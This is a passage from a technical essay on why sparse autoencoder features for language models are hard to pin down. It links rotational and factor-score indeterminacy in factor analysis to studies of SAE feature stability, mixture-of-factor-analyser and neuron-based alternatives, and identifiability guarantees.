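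The main experiment used nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with d = 512, each trained from different random starting weights. McCann used an SAE trained on one copy to reconstruct the activations of another, and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean activation. Average explained variance was between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 after a Procrustes rotation of the activations.

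Some rotation was expected, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. In practice, a single matrix that takes little compute to fit makes one model's SAE work on another. When the map is a rotation, probes and steering vectors also move between models by the same rule, because the inverse of R is its transpose.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that two models have the same features. In a much smaller transformer that McCann trained to match brackets, an SAE scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. So an SAE can do well on any data with the right covariance. A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's strengths in the two models was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after. At the best layer, about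 half of the features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation recovers some shared structure, but many features do not carry over well.

McCann makes the stronger claim that the rotation is indistinguishable from one drawn uniformly at random. Its average distance from the identity matrix is 31.99, against an expected 32.00 for random rotations. Its eigenvalues also have the expected distribution, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value of about 1.000 for each of 56 rotations. If the test's assumptions held, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the test assumes independent draws, and the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each other, which spaces them more evenly and pushes the p-values towards 1. The eigenvalues also don't depend on which directions the rotation turns, so the test can't rule out a rotation that treats some directions specially.

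Another of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy of Pythia and compared their dictionaries without any rotation. The average cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 features would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The findings would be compatible if the SAEs had started from the same random weights and most features had barely moved during training. The high cosines would then reflect that shared starting point rather than anything the language models had learned.

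## Rotation in factor analysis and unstable SAE features

The rotations in the previous section mapped one model's activations onto another's. Rotation is also a problem when we try to explain a single dataset by hidden factors, because rotated factors can fit exactly as well. Psychologists argued about this in the 1930s, when they were trying to identify the mental abilities behind test scores. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem, since two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features.

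### Two explanations of the same test scores

Factor analysis describes d observed variables x, measured from their means, as

x = Λz + ε,

where z holds the values of k hidden factors and k is smaller than d. The d × k matrix Λ contains the loadings: entry (i, j) is the change in variable i when factor j rises by one. The factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The noise ε is independent for each variable, so its covariance matrix Ψ is diagonal. The covariance of x is therefore

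ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

Let Q be any k × k rotation matrix, which means that QQᵀ = I. If we replace the loadings Λ with ΛQ, the first term becomes

(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ,

so the covariance doesn't change. The factors that go with the new loadings are Qᵀz. They are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and they predict the same values of x, since ΛQQᵀz = Λz. If the factors and the noise are Gaussian, the covariance determines the whole distribution of x, so even unlimited data can't favour one set of loadings over the other. Statisticians call this rotational indeterminacy. With two factors there is one free angle, and with ten there are 45.

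For example, suppose pupils take two verbal tests and two numerical ones.

| Test | Loadings | Loadings after a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Reading | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Algebra | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

With the first loadings, pupils have a verbal ability and a numerical ability. With the second, they have a general ability that raises scores equally on every test, and a leaning towards numbers that raises scores in arithmetic and algebra but lowers them in vocabulary and reading. Both sets of loadings give a covariance of 1 between two different tests of the same kind and 0 between a verbal test and a numerical one. PCA can't distinguish the two sets, because the two factors account for equal variance.

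Spearman and Thurstone disagreed about real test scores in much the same way. Spearman believed that a general intelligence contributes to every test. In 1938 Thurstone analysed a battery of 56 tests and described about seven separate abilities, such as verbal comprehension and skill with numbers. Spearman reworked Thurstone's data the following year and found a general factor. Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin stated the problem precisely in 1956, when they showed that Gaussian data contain no information about where to draw the axes. Rohe and Zeng (2022) write in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that textbooks still report this result but recommend rotation anyway, because it makes factors easier to interpret.

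### What can fix the axes

Thurstone looked for axes with what he called simple structure, in which each test depends on only a few factors and most loadings are zero. One way to find such axes is to minimise the sum of the absolute loadings, which is called the ℓ1 rotation criterion. The sum is 4 for the first set of loadings in the table and about 5.7 for the second, so minimising it gives the verbal and numerical abilities.

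Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, is more popular. It maximises

V = Σⱼ [ (1/d) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/d) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²)² ],

where λᵢⱼ is the loading of variable i on factor j. The bracket is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor. In the example V is 0.5 before the turn and zero after it. To see why varimax favours zeros, take one variable whose loadings satisfy λ₁² + λ₂² = 1. Then λ₁⁴ + λ₂⁴ = 1 − 2λ₁²λ₂², which is largest when one of the loadings is zero.

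So far this is only a preference for explanations that are easy to describe. Whether the chosen axes are the right ones depends on how the factors are distributed. Anderson and Rubin's result assumes Gaussian factors, so it doesn't apply to other distributions. In 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed that independent variables have a rotationally symmetric distribution only if they are Gaussian. For two variables with the same smooth density f, symmetry means that log f(z₁) + log f(z₂) depends only on z₁² + z₂². This forces log f to be a constant plus a multiple of z², so f is Gaussian. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, rotating them changes the distribution, and we can recover the axes from the data.

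A common version of independent component analysis (ICA) whitens the data and then looks for the rotation that makes the components as far from Gaussian as possible, because mixtures of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. One measure of how far a variable is from Gaussian is kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable and higher for one with heavy tails. A factor that is zero 90% of the time and Gaussian otherwise has a kurtosis of 30, while an equal mixture of two independent factors of this kind has a kurtosis of 16.5.

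Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax has always done the same thing. When applied to the factors' values instead of their loadings, it maximises a sum of fourth powers, which amounts to maximising kurtosis. They prove that, under a broad class of models, PCA followed by varimax recovers independent factors whose kurtosis is above 3. Varimax would find the wrong axes for factors spread evenly over an interval, because their kurtosis is 1.8 on the true axes and 2.4 after a 45-degree turn.

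Thurstone had a practical check for this condition, although he didn't describe it in these terms. He told analysts to plot the factors against each other and look for radial streaks, which are points spread along lines through the origin. Independent heavy-tailed factors produce these streaks because most points have a large value on at most one factor. Rohe and Zeng found streaks in a table of citations among 22,688 academic journals. The principal component axes cut across the streaks. Varimax rotated the axes to line up with them, and the rotated factors corresponded to academic fields.

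Even when the true loadings are sparse, varimax may not find them exactly. If we add a fifth test to the example, word problems, with loadings (1, 0.5), varimax turns the axes by about 4.5 degrees and gives vocabulary a loading of −0.08 on numerical ability, when the true value is zero. Testing more pupils won't help, because this happens even if we know the covariance perfectly. Fourth powers are so flat near zero that replacing zeros with small loadings barely lowers the varimax score, while the turn raises the contribution from word problems. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Vintage Rotation* that every rotation criterion that is smooth and ignores the signs of loadings has this bias for some sparse loadings. The bias can vanish as the number of variables grows, but Rohe and Zeng's bound on the error shrinks so slowly that cutting it to a tenth takes ten thousand times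 as many variables.

The sum of absolute loadings has a sharp corner at zero, so replacing a zero with a small loading increases that term by the full size of the loading. In the five-test example, the ℓ1 criterion leaves the axes where they should be, but it would start to turn them if there were more than eight tests like the word problems. Cui and colleagues avoid this by capping the penalty, so that large loadings no longer affect where the axes go.

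### Why sparse autoencoders are not free to rotate

An SAE reconstructs an activation as Dz, so its dictionary D corresponds to the loadings and its code z to the factors. Replacing D with DQ and z with Qᵀz gives the same reconstruction for any rotation Q, but the sparsity penalty favors some rotations over others. For example, if a single feature is active with strength 1, a 45-degree rotation can replace it with two entries of size 0.71, which raises the ℓ1 penalty from 1 to 1.41. One of the new entries may also be negative, which most SAEs don't allow. In a TopK SAE, which permits a fixed number k of active features, the rotated code uses two of them instead of one.

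The encoder also restricts rotation, because it applies its nonlinearity to each feature separately. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that reordering the features of such a network doesn't change its function. Rescaling them doesn't either if the nonlinearity is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but SAE training usually prevents rescaling by fixing the length of each dictionary entry. Neither reordering nor rescaling produces different features, so exact rotational indeterminacy can't explain why SAEs learn different features.

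A theorem from sparse coding even suggests that they should agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) apply it to TopK SAEs in *Position*. The theorem requires the spark condition, which says that no two different codes with at most k active features give the same activation. Equivalently, any 2k dictionary entries must be linearly independent. If two dictionaries meet this condition, and both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations from codes with k active features, they are the same apart from the order and scale of their entries. This holds even if the dictionaries have more entries than the activations have dimensions.

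The theorem is hard to apply to language models, however. For a dictionary of n features with k active at a time, it uses k × (n choose k)² activations. That is about 940,000 for 16 features with 3 active, and roughly 10³⁶³ for 16,384 features with 64 active. Fewer may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues tested the smaller case on 50,000 artificial activations, and TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty. But the theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, and real SAEs leave a substantial part of each activation unexplained.

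### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, using the pairing with the highest average cosine. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and dictionary vectors both led to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

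Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted where it was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10 with it, lower than the roughly 0.15 expected from the best of 32,768 random directions. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have seen this feature.

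Song and colleagues reported a more optimistic result, an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features for TopK SAEs, using a measure borrowed from ICA. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on another part of Pythia-160M. Their result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to, because their average gives partial credit to poor matches and their dictionary was half the size. They also chose each SAE's settings to maximise consistency across the three runs they reported, which favours a high score. Common features were much more consistent than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the 33 most frequently active features and 0.51 for the 127 rarest.

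Matched features with a higher cosine also had more similar descriptions, which supports using the cosine as a measure of agreement. A language model rated the similarity of automatically written descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and pairs with a cosine of about 0.1 scored 1.7.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did the most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature is to reappear, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in a newly trained SAE. The average probability was about 0.75, but features varied widely. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The table compares several types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

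| Type of SAE | Average number of active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty were by far the most stable, but they explained less of the variance. Greater stability doesn't always mean less variance explained, since JumpReLU matched the best TopK SAE on that measure with a third as many unstable features. Paulo and Belrose also found that ℓ1 SAEs are more consistent with one another than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Inactive features may account for the conflict. Many features in Song and colleagues' ordinary SAEs were almost never active. A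 feature that is never active gets little training and can stay close to its random starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive such features.

The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones.

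As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic feature descriptions could still score well. Retraining an SAE can therefore reveal a failure that description scores do not show.

### Local minima and near ties

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local minima, with the starting point determining which one training reaches. This would be a problem with optimisation rather than identifiability, since there could still be a single best dictionary that training fails to find. Longer training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

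Another of their experiments suggests that the competing dictionaries fit almost equally well. They pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them to initialize a new SAE with the usual number of features. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Sparsity rules out most rotations, but the differences in loss between some quite different dictionaries are small and may not be enough to steer training towards one of them.

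Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the ties arise inside subspaces shared by many features. They demonstrated this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 8 of them active at a time. They placed 80 in general position and the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the first 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The spark condition fails here because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The same activation can therefore have several equally sparse codes, which is in effect the indeterminacy of factor analysis within the plane.

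Rotation within the plane probably isn't the whole explanation, even in this example. With a cosine threshold of 0.7, a feature matches any direction within almost 46 degrees of it, so three features spaced evenly around the plane would match a random direction in it 76% of the time. The observed rate is much lower, which suggests that the SAEs learned very few features in the plane, or that the features they learned pointed partly out of it.

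For the real SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. But these subspaces were large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the activation's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A random subspace of 470 dimensions would capture 61% of the squared length of any set of vectors on average, so some overlap between SAEs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one mechanism and don't claim that it produces every unstable feature.

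Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features with close neighbours were more stable. They had expected the opposite, as we might if rotation within crowded subspaces were the main cause of instability. They trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70m and averaged each feature's cosines with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. With 64 active features, a higher average predicted that a feature would reappear in both other SAEs, with an AUROC of 0.82. Activation frequency had an AUROC of only 0.61.

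Crowding could produce false matches, because a feature in a dense region is more likely to have some neighbour above the threshold in another SAE. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for second-best matches, so most of the matches were genuine. They suggest that crowded regions contain concepts important enough for every SAE to learn, and that isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights. This is evidence against the simplest version of the subspace account, but it doesn't rule the account out, since ten close neighbours are a poor guide to what happens in hundreds of dimensions.

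The share of stable features fell from 64% with 64 active features to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Part of the last drop comes from rarely active features, because with 256 active, 79% of the features were active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. But among the rest, only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70m has d = 512, so with 256 active features the spark condition would require every set of 512 dictionary entries to be linearly independent, which is the most that 512 dimensions allow. With so many features active, sparsity may do little to determine the axes.

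All of these percentages probably overstate how reproducible SAEs are in practice. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each kept the training data and its order fixed across their SAEs, which makes the SAEs more likely to learn similar features.

### Subspaces instead of directions

One response to the problem is to stop interpreting individual directions and interpret the subspace, which rotation leaves unchanged. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with mixtures of factor analysers, a method from the 1990s. They divide activation space into K regions and fit a separate factor model in each, so that the density of an activation h is

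p(h) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(h; μⱼ, ΛⱼΛⱼᵀ + Ψ).

Here N is the Gaussian density, πⱼ is the share of activations in region j, μⱼ is the region's centre, and Λⱼ contains its loadings. The mixtures had up to 32,000 regions with ten factors each and were trained on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. The mixture describes an activation by the region it belongs to and its offset within that region's ten-dimensional subspace. One region in Llama covers film and television genres, and another contains uses of the word "National".

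Shafran and colleagues state the rotation problem and conclude that the subspace is the meaningful object. Yet they list the words that individual loadings promote, such as "fantasy" and "tale" for one and "sitcom" and "television" for another, and classify loadings as semantic or syntactic. Their model doesn't identify those individual axes, so rotating the loadings to mix fantasy with sitcoms would leave the likelihood unchanged. If the values within a region are heavy-tailed, a varimax rotation could better justify the choice of axes.

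They report that 96% of a typical mixture decomposition was interpretable, weighted by the length of each part, compared with 29% for SAEs. The comparison is uneven because a mixture's decomposition has two parts while an SAE's has many, and because the parts were judged differently. People judged the mixture's offset by comparing an activation with its neighbours and with distant points in the same region. For SAEs, a language model judged whether an existing description of each feature fitted the text.

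Testing whether the parts control the model's behaviour is more informative. In one benchmark, researchers try to change a single attribute of a place, such as its continent, by replacing only the components that carry it. For continents in Gemma, the mixture succeeded 86% of the time and an SAE 72%. The mixture beat SAEs on all eight combinations of model and task, though a supervised method beat the mixture on six of them. Dropping the subspaces and using only the centres of the regions worked just as well for facts about places, but it cut the success rate in Gemma from 80% to 39% on a task that required tracking the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

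Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered the models better than SAE features did in most of the settings that Shafran and colleagues tested, although describing the concept in the prompt worked even better. The rotation problem within each region no longer matters, but a mixture's likelihood has many local maxima, so the regions themselves can change with the starting point of the fit.

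### Returning to the neurons

Another way to fix the axes is to use the network's own neurons. Between two purely linear layers, a rotation wouldn't affect the output, because the second layer's weights could undo it. But an MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately between its linear layers, and rotating before that function and rotating back afterwards can change the result. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The function the network computes therefore depends on the neuron axes.

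This argument applies inside the MLP block but not to the residual stream, where the basic architecture has no preferred axes. Some of the residual stream's coordinates still have much larger values than the rest. In a LessWrong post, Caples and Neuhaus discuss the suspicion that Adam, the usual training algorithm, causes this by adjusting its step size separately for each coordinate. An axis can therefore stand out because of how the network was trained, even if it doesn't represent a concept.

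Recent evidence suggests that individual neurons stand for concepts more often than researchers used to expect. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one function and how many of a neuron's weak activations the auditor considers.

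In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the weak activations matter. They used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its expert blocks, and set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons were enough to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

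Shone and Dunlap explain part of the disagreement with earlier work by looking at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap also find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. In their practical tests, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

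The sparsity that Tigges and colleagues measured doesn't carry over to every model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss for each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. So explaining a single prediction may involve more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

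Neurons avoid one source of SAE instability because finding them doesn't require training a second network. Two researchers who study the same model will therefore study the same axes. But retraining the model from different starting weights would still produce a different set of neurons.

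## Known dictionary, uncertain codes: the factor score problem

Once we have settled the rotation, and with it the loadings of a factor model or the dictionary of an SAE, we still have to work out the factors' values for each observation. Psychologists need these values to say how much verbal ability a particular pupil has. Interpretability researchers need the equivalent, called the code, to say which features are active on a particular token. Even with unlimited data, several sets of values can fit equally well.

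### More unknowns than measurements

In the factor model x = Λz + ε, each pupil's d test scores give d equations in k + d unknowns. The unknowns are the k common factors in z and the d noise terms in ε, which psychologists call unique factors. The model also restricts the variances and correlations of the factors and the noise, but not enough to determine their values.

To see why, take a single factor z. Let ẑ be its best linear prediction from the test scores and R² the share of its variance that ẑ accounts for. Then z = ẑ + e, where e has variance 1 − R² and is uncorrelated with every test. Now flip the sign of e:

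z′ = ẑ − e.

The new factor has the same variance as the old one and the same covariance with every test. If we recompute the noise as x − Λz′, it also meets all the model's requirements, so the test scores can't favour z over z′. The correlation between the two is

R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1,

and no two valid versions of the factor can correlate less than this. If the tests predict 80% of the factor's variance, two versions can correlate as low as 0.6. If they predict 50%, the correlation can be zero, and a pupil's score on one version then says nothing about the score on the other.

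The mathematician Edwin Wilson discovered the factor score problem in the 1920s. He tried to explain it to Spearman over dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow, and in 1928 Wilson raised it in a review of Spearman's book on general intelligence. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces the later history. In the 1930s, Henry Piaggio split the general factor into a determinate part and an arbitrary part. In 1955, Louis Guttman extended the result to any number of correlated factors and used 2R² − 1 to measure how serious the problem is.

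Steiger's *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* gives a general formula in which the arbitrary part can be any random numbers that have the right variance and are unrelated to the tests, so it doesn't have to come from the pupils. Steiger stresses that this problem remains even when we know the covariance exactly, so it isn't a sampling problem.

R² can be low in quite ordinary cases. Ward, in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, works out that if two equally good tests of one ability have a correlation of 1/3, two versions of the ability can be uncorrelated. Adding more tests of the same kind helps:

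| Number of tests | R² | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 198 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Ward recommends at least six to eight items per scale. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) suggests that factor scores should share at least 50% of their variance with the factor, and preferably 80% or 90%. By Guttman's formula, scores that share only 50% are compatible with two uncorrelated versions of the factor.

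In the 1980s, David Bartholomew argued that psychologists should treat the factor as a random variable and report the uncertainty in its value. If R² = 0.5, for example, a pupil's factor value would have a standard deviation of 0.71 around the predicted score, compared with 1 for the factor itself. Peeters agrees that researchers should report this uncertainty but points out that doing so doesn't reduce it.

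### When the problem disappears

For one factor with loadings λᵢ and noise variances ψᵢ, the unpredictable share of the variance is

1 − R² = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ λᵢ²/ψᵢ).

Each test adds its signal-to-noise ratio to the sum. If these ratios stay above a positive minimum, the sum grows without limit as we add tests, and R² approaches 1. Peeters proves a version of this for several factors, without requiring Gaussian data. The number of factors must stay finite and below half the number of variables, each factor must affect a fixed fraction of the variables, and the non-zero loadings must not shrink towards zero relative to the noise.

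Peeters treats the factor model as a linear autoencoder and uses it to explain posterior collapse, a known failure of variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress data into a few random hidden variables. In posterior collapse, which happens sometimes, a hidden variable carries no information about the input. Peeters argues that this is the extreme case of factor indeterminacy, with R² near zero, and not the fault of the training method, which researchers often blame. The proofs cover the linear model, and Peeters extends the conclusion to deep networks with a thought experiment.

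Steiger had already objected to solving the problem with an unlimited supply of variables, because analysts have only the variables they measured, and it is circular to assume that new ones would depend on the same factors. Steiger wrote that the problem disappears only in "a kind of factor analytic never-never land". Peeters is considering data with thousands of measurements, where the limit of infinitely many variables is a reasonable approximation. Activations also have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the approximation might seem reasonable for them too.

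But an SAE does not meet the condition on the number of factors. The theorem requires fewer than half as many factors as measurements, and a dictionary of 16,384 features for activations with d = 768 has 21 times as many. If we use only covariances and the factors are uncorrelated, the R² values are the diagonal entries of Λᵀ(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹Λ. Their sum is at most d, because it equals the trace of ΛΛᵀ(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹, whose d eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1. The average R² is therefore at most 768/16,384, or 0.047. For a feature with this R², Guttman's bound is −0.91, so two equally valid versions of the feature could be strongly negatively correlated.

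In factor analysis with few factors, the uncertainty comes from noise, and without noise we could solve for the factors exactly. An SAE has more features than dimensions, so h = Dz has infinitely many solutions even if the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly, and it needs sparsity to narrow them down.

### How sparse is sparse enough?

If we knew which 64 features were active, we would have 768 equations for 64 strengths, which is more than enough. Finding the right set is difficult because a different set of 64 may give the same activation.

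A classical condition rules this out. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its entries. A code with k active features is the only one with k or fewer that gives its activation if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To prove this, suppose two different codes, each with at most k active features, give the same activation. Their difference w has at most 2k non-zero entries and satisfies Dw = 0. Let wᵢ be the entry of w with the largest absolute value. Since Dw = 0, wᵢdᵢ equals minus the sum of the other terms wⱼdⱼ. After we take the dot product of both sides with dᵢ, the left side has absolute value |wᵢ| and the right side has absolute value at most (2k − 1)μ|wᵢ|. So (2k − 1)μ must be at least 1, which contradicts the condition.

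Coherence can't be arbitrarily small when features outnumber dimensions. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, is

μ ≥ √[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))].

It follows from the n × n table of dot products between the dictionary entries. This table has trace n and at most d non-zero eigenvalues, so the squares of its values add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal contributes n of this sum, and the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different entries contribute the rest.

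For n = 16,384 and d = 768, the bound is 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features even for an ideal dictionary of this size, while SAEs often use 64. Real dictionaries will fall well short of the ideal. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the two closest have a cosine of about 0.21, which reduces the guarantee to two active features.

The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so when it fails, the codes may still be unique, but showing this takes another argument. The condition is very pessimistic because it depends on the single worst pair in the dictionary and has to cover every possible combination of features. Any 768 random directions in 768 dimensions are linearly independent with probability one, so by the spark condition from the previous section, a random dictionary has unique codes for up to 384 active features. The coherence guarantee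 for the same dictionary covers only 2.

### Two codes for the same activation

Trained dictionaries aren't random, and related concepts may well produce related directions. Suppose an SAE has features for "dog" and "young" along perpendicular directions, and a third for "puppy" that points halfway between them. The activation 2 × dog + 1 × young then has two codes:

- "dog" with strength 2 and "young" with strength 1
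- "dog" with strength 1 and "puppy" with strength 1.41

Each code rebuilds the activation perfectly using two features, so they tie on the usual criteria for a TopK SAE, reconstruction error and the number of active features. But someone reading the codes would describe the activation differently in each case. The geometry is the same as in the plane of features in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, except that here the dictionary is fixed and only the code varies.

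We can break the tie with another criterion. An ℓ1 penalty selects the second code, since its strengths add up to 2.41 instead of 3. We could also pick the code that takes the fewest bits to transmit, which tends to be one whose features have strengths close to their usual values. These criteria can select different codes, and choosing one means assuming something about how the model combines concepts.

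Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a general version of the argument in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Four of the dictionary's entries lie in one plane, so either of two pairs can produce any point in that plane.

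Their "impossibility theorem" establishes only that such dictionaries exist, and they describe the underlying result as well known. All the entries of their dictionary lie in a k-dimensional subspace, where k is the number of active features, so a dictionary like this could reconstruct real activations only if those activations lay close to such a small subspace. Whether trained SAEs have the same problem is an empirical question.

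### Restricted isometry

Exact uniqueness is also too weak for practical purposes. Real SAEs leave an error, so we need to know whether two codes that both come close to the activation must be similar to each other. The restricted isometry property ensures this. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k non-zero entries, so that small sets of dictionary entries behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If two codes from the same dictionary both rebuild an activation to within a distance ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, and the codes themselves differ by at most

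2ε / √(1 − δ).

Checking the property directly is impractical because, with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 entries to test. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the inequality only for combinations that occur in the data, meaning the features active on one input together with those active on another. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this approximate condition and reconstruct activations well, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, apart from order and sign. The differences go to zero as the reconstruction error does.

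The theorem also requires features to occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. After a conference had accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated the proofs into Lean, a proof checker, and found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one.

Current SAEs have too much reconstruction error for this kind of guarantee to be useful. Nelson and colleagues scaled activations to length 1, and their standard TopK SAE for Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to ε of about 0.41. Even with perfectly perpendicular entries, the bound above would let two codes differ by 0.81. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, 1 − δ would be at most about 0.46, and the bound would be 1.2, which is more than the activation's length.

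### Making codes more consistent

Nelson and colleagues also made three successive changes to the SAE's design. First, they allowed negative strengths and kept the k largest in absolute value, partly because ordinary SAEs often learn two opposite entries for a single concept. Then they added a penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition, which gives their "identifiable SAE", or iSAE. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

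They trained each version with several random seeds on 512 million activations from Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 4,096 features, with 40 active at a time. After pairing the features of two SAEs, they measured overlap as the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either. They also measured the distance between the codes relative to their average length.

| SAE | Squared error | Overlap of active features | Distance between codes | Cosine between matched entries |
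|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |

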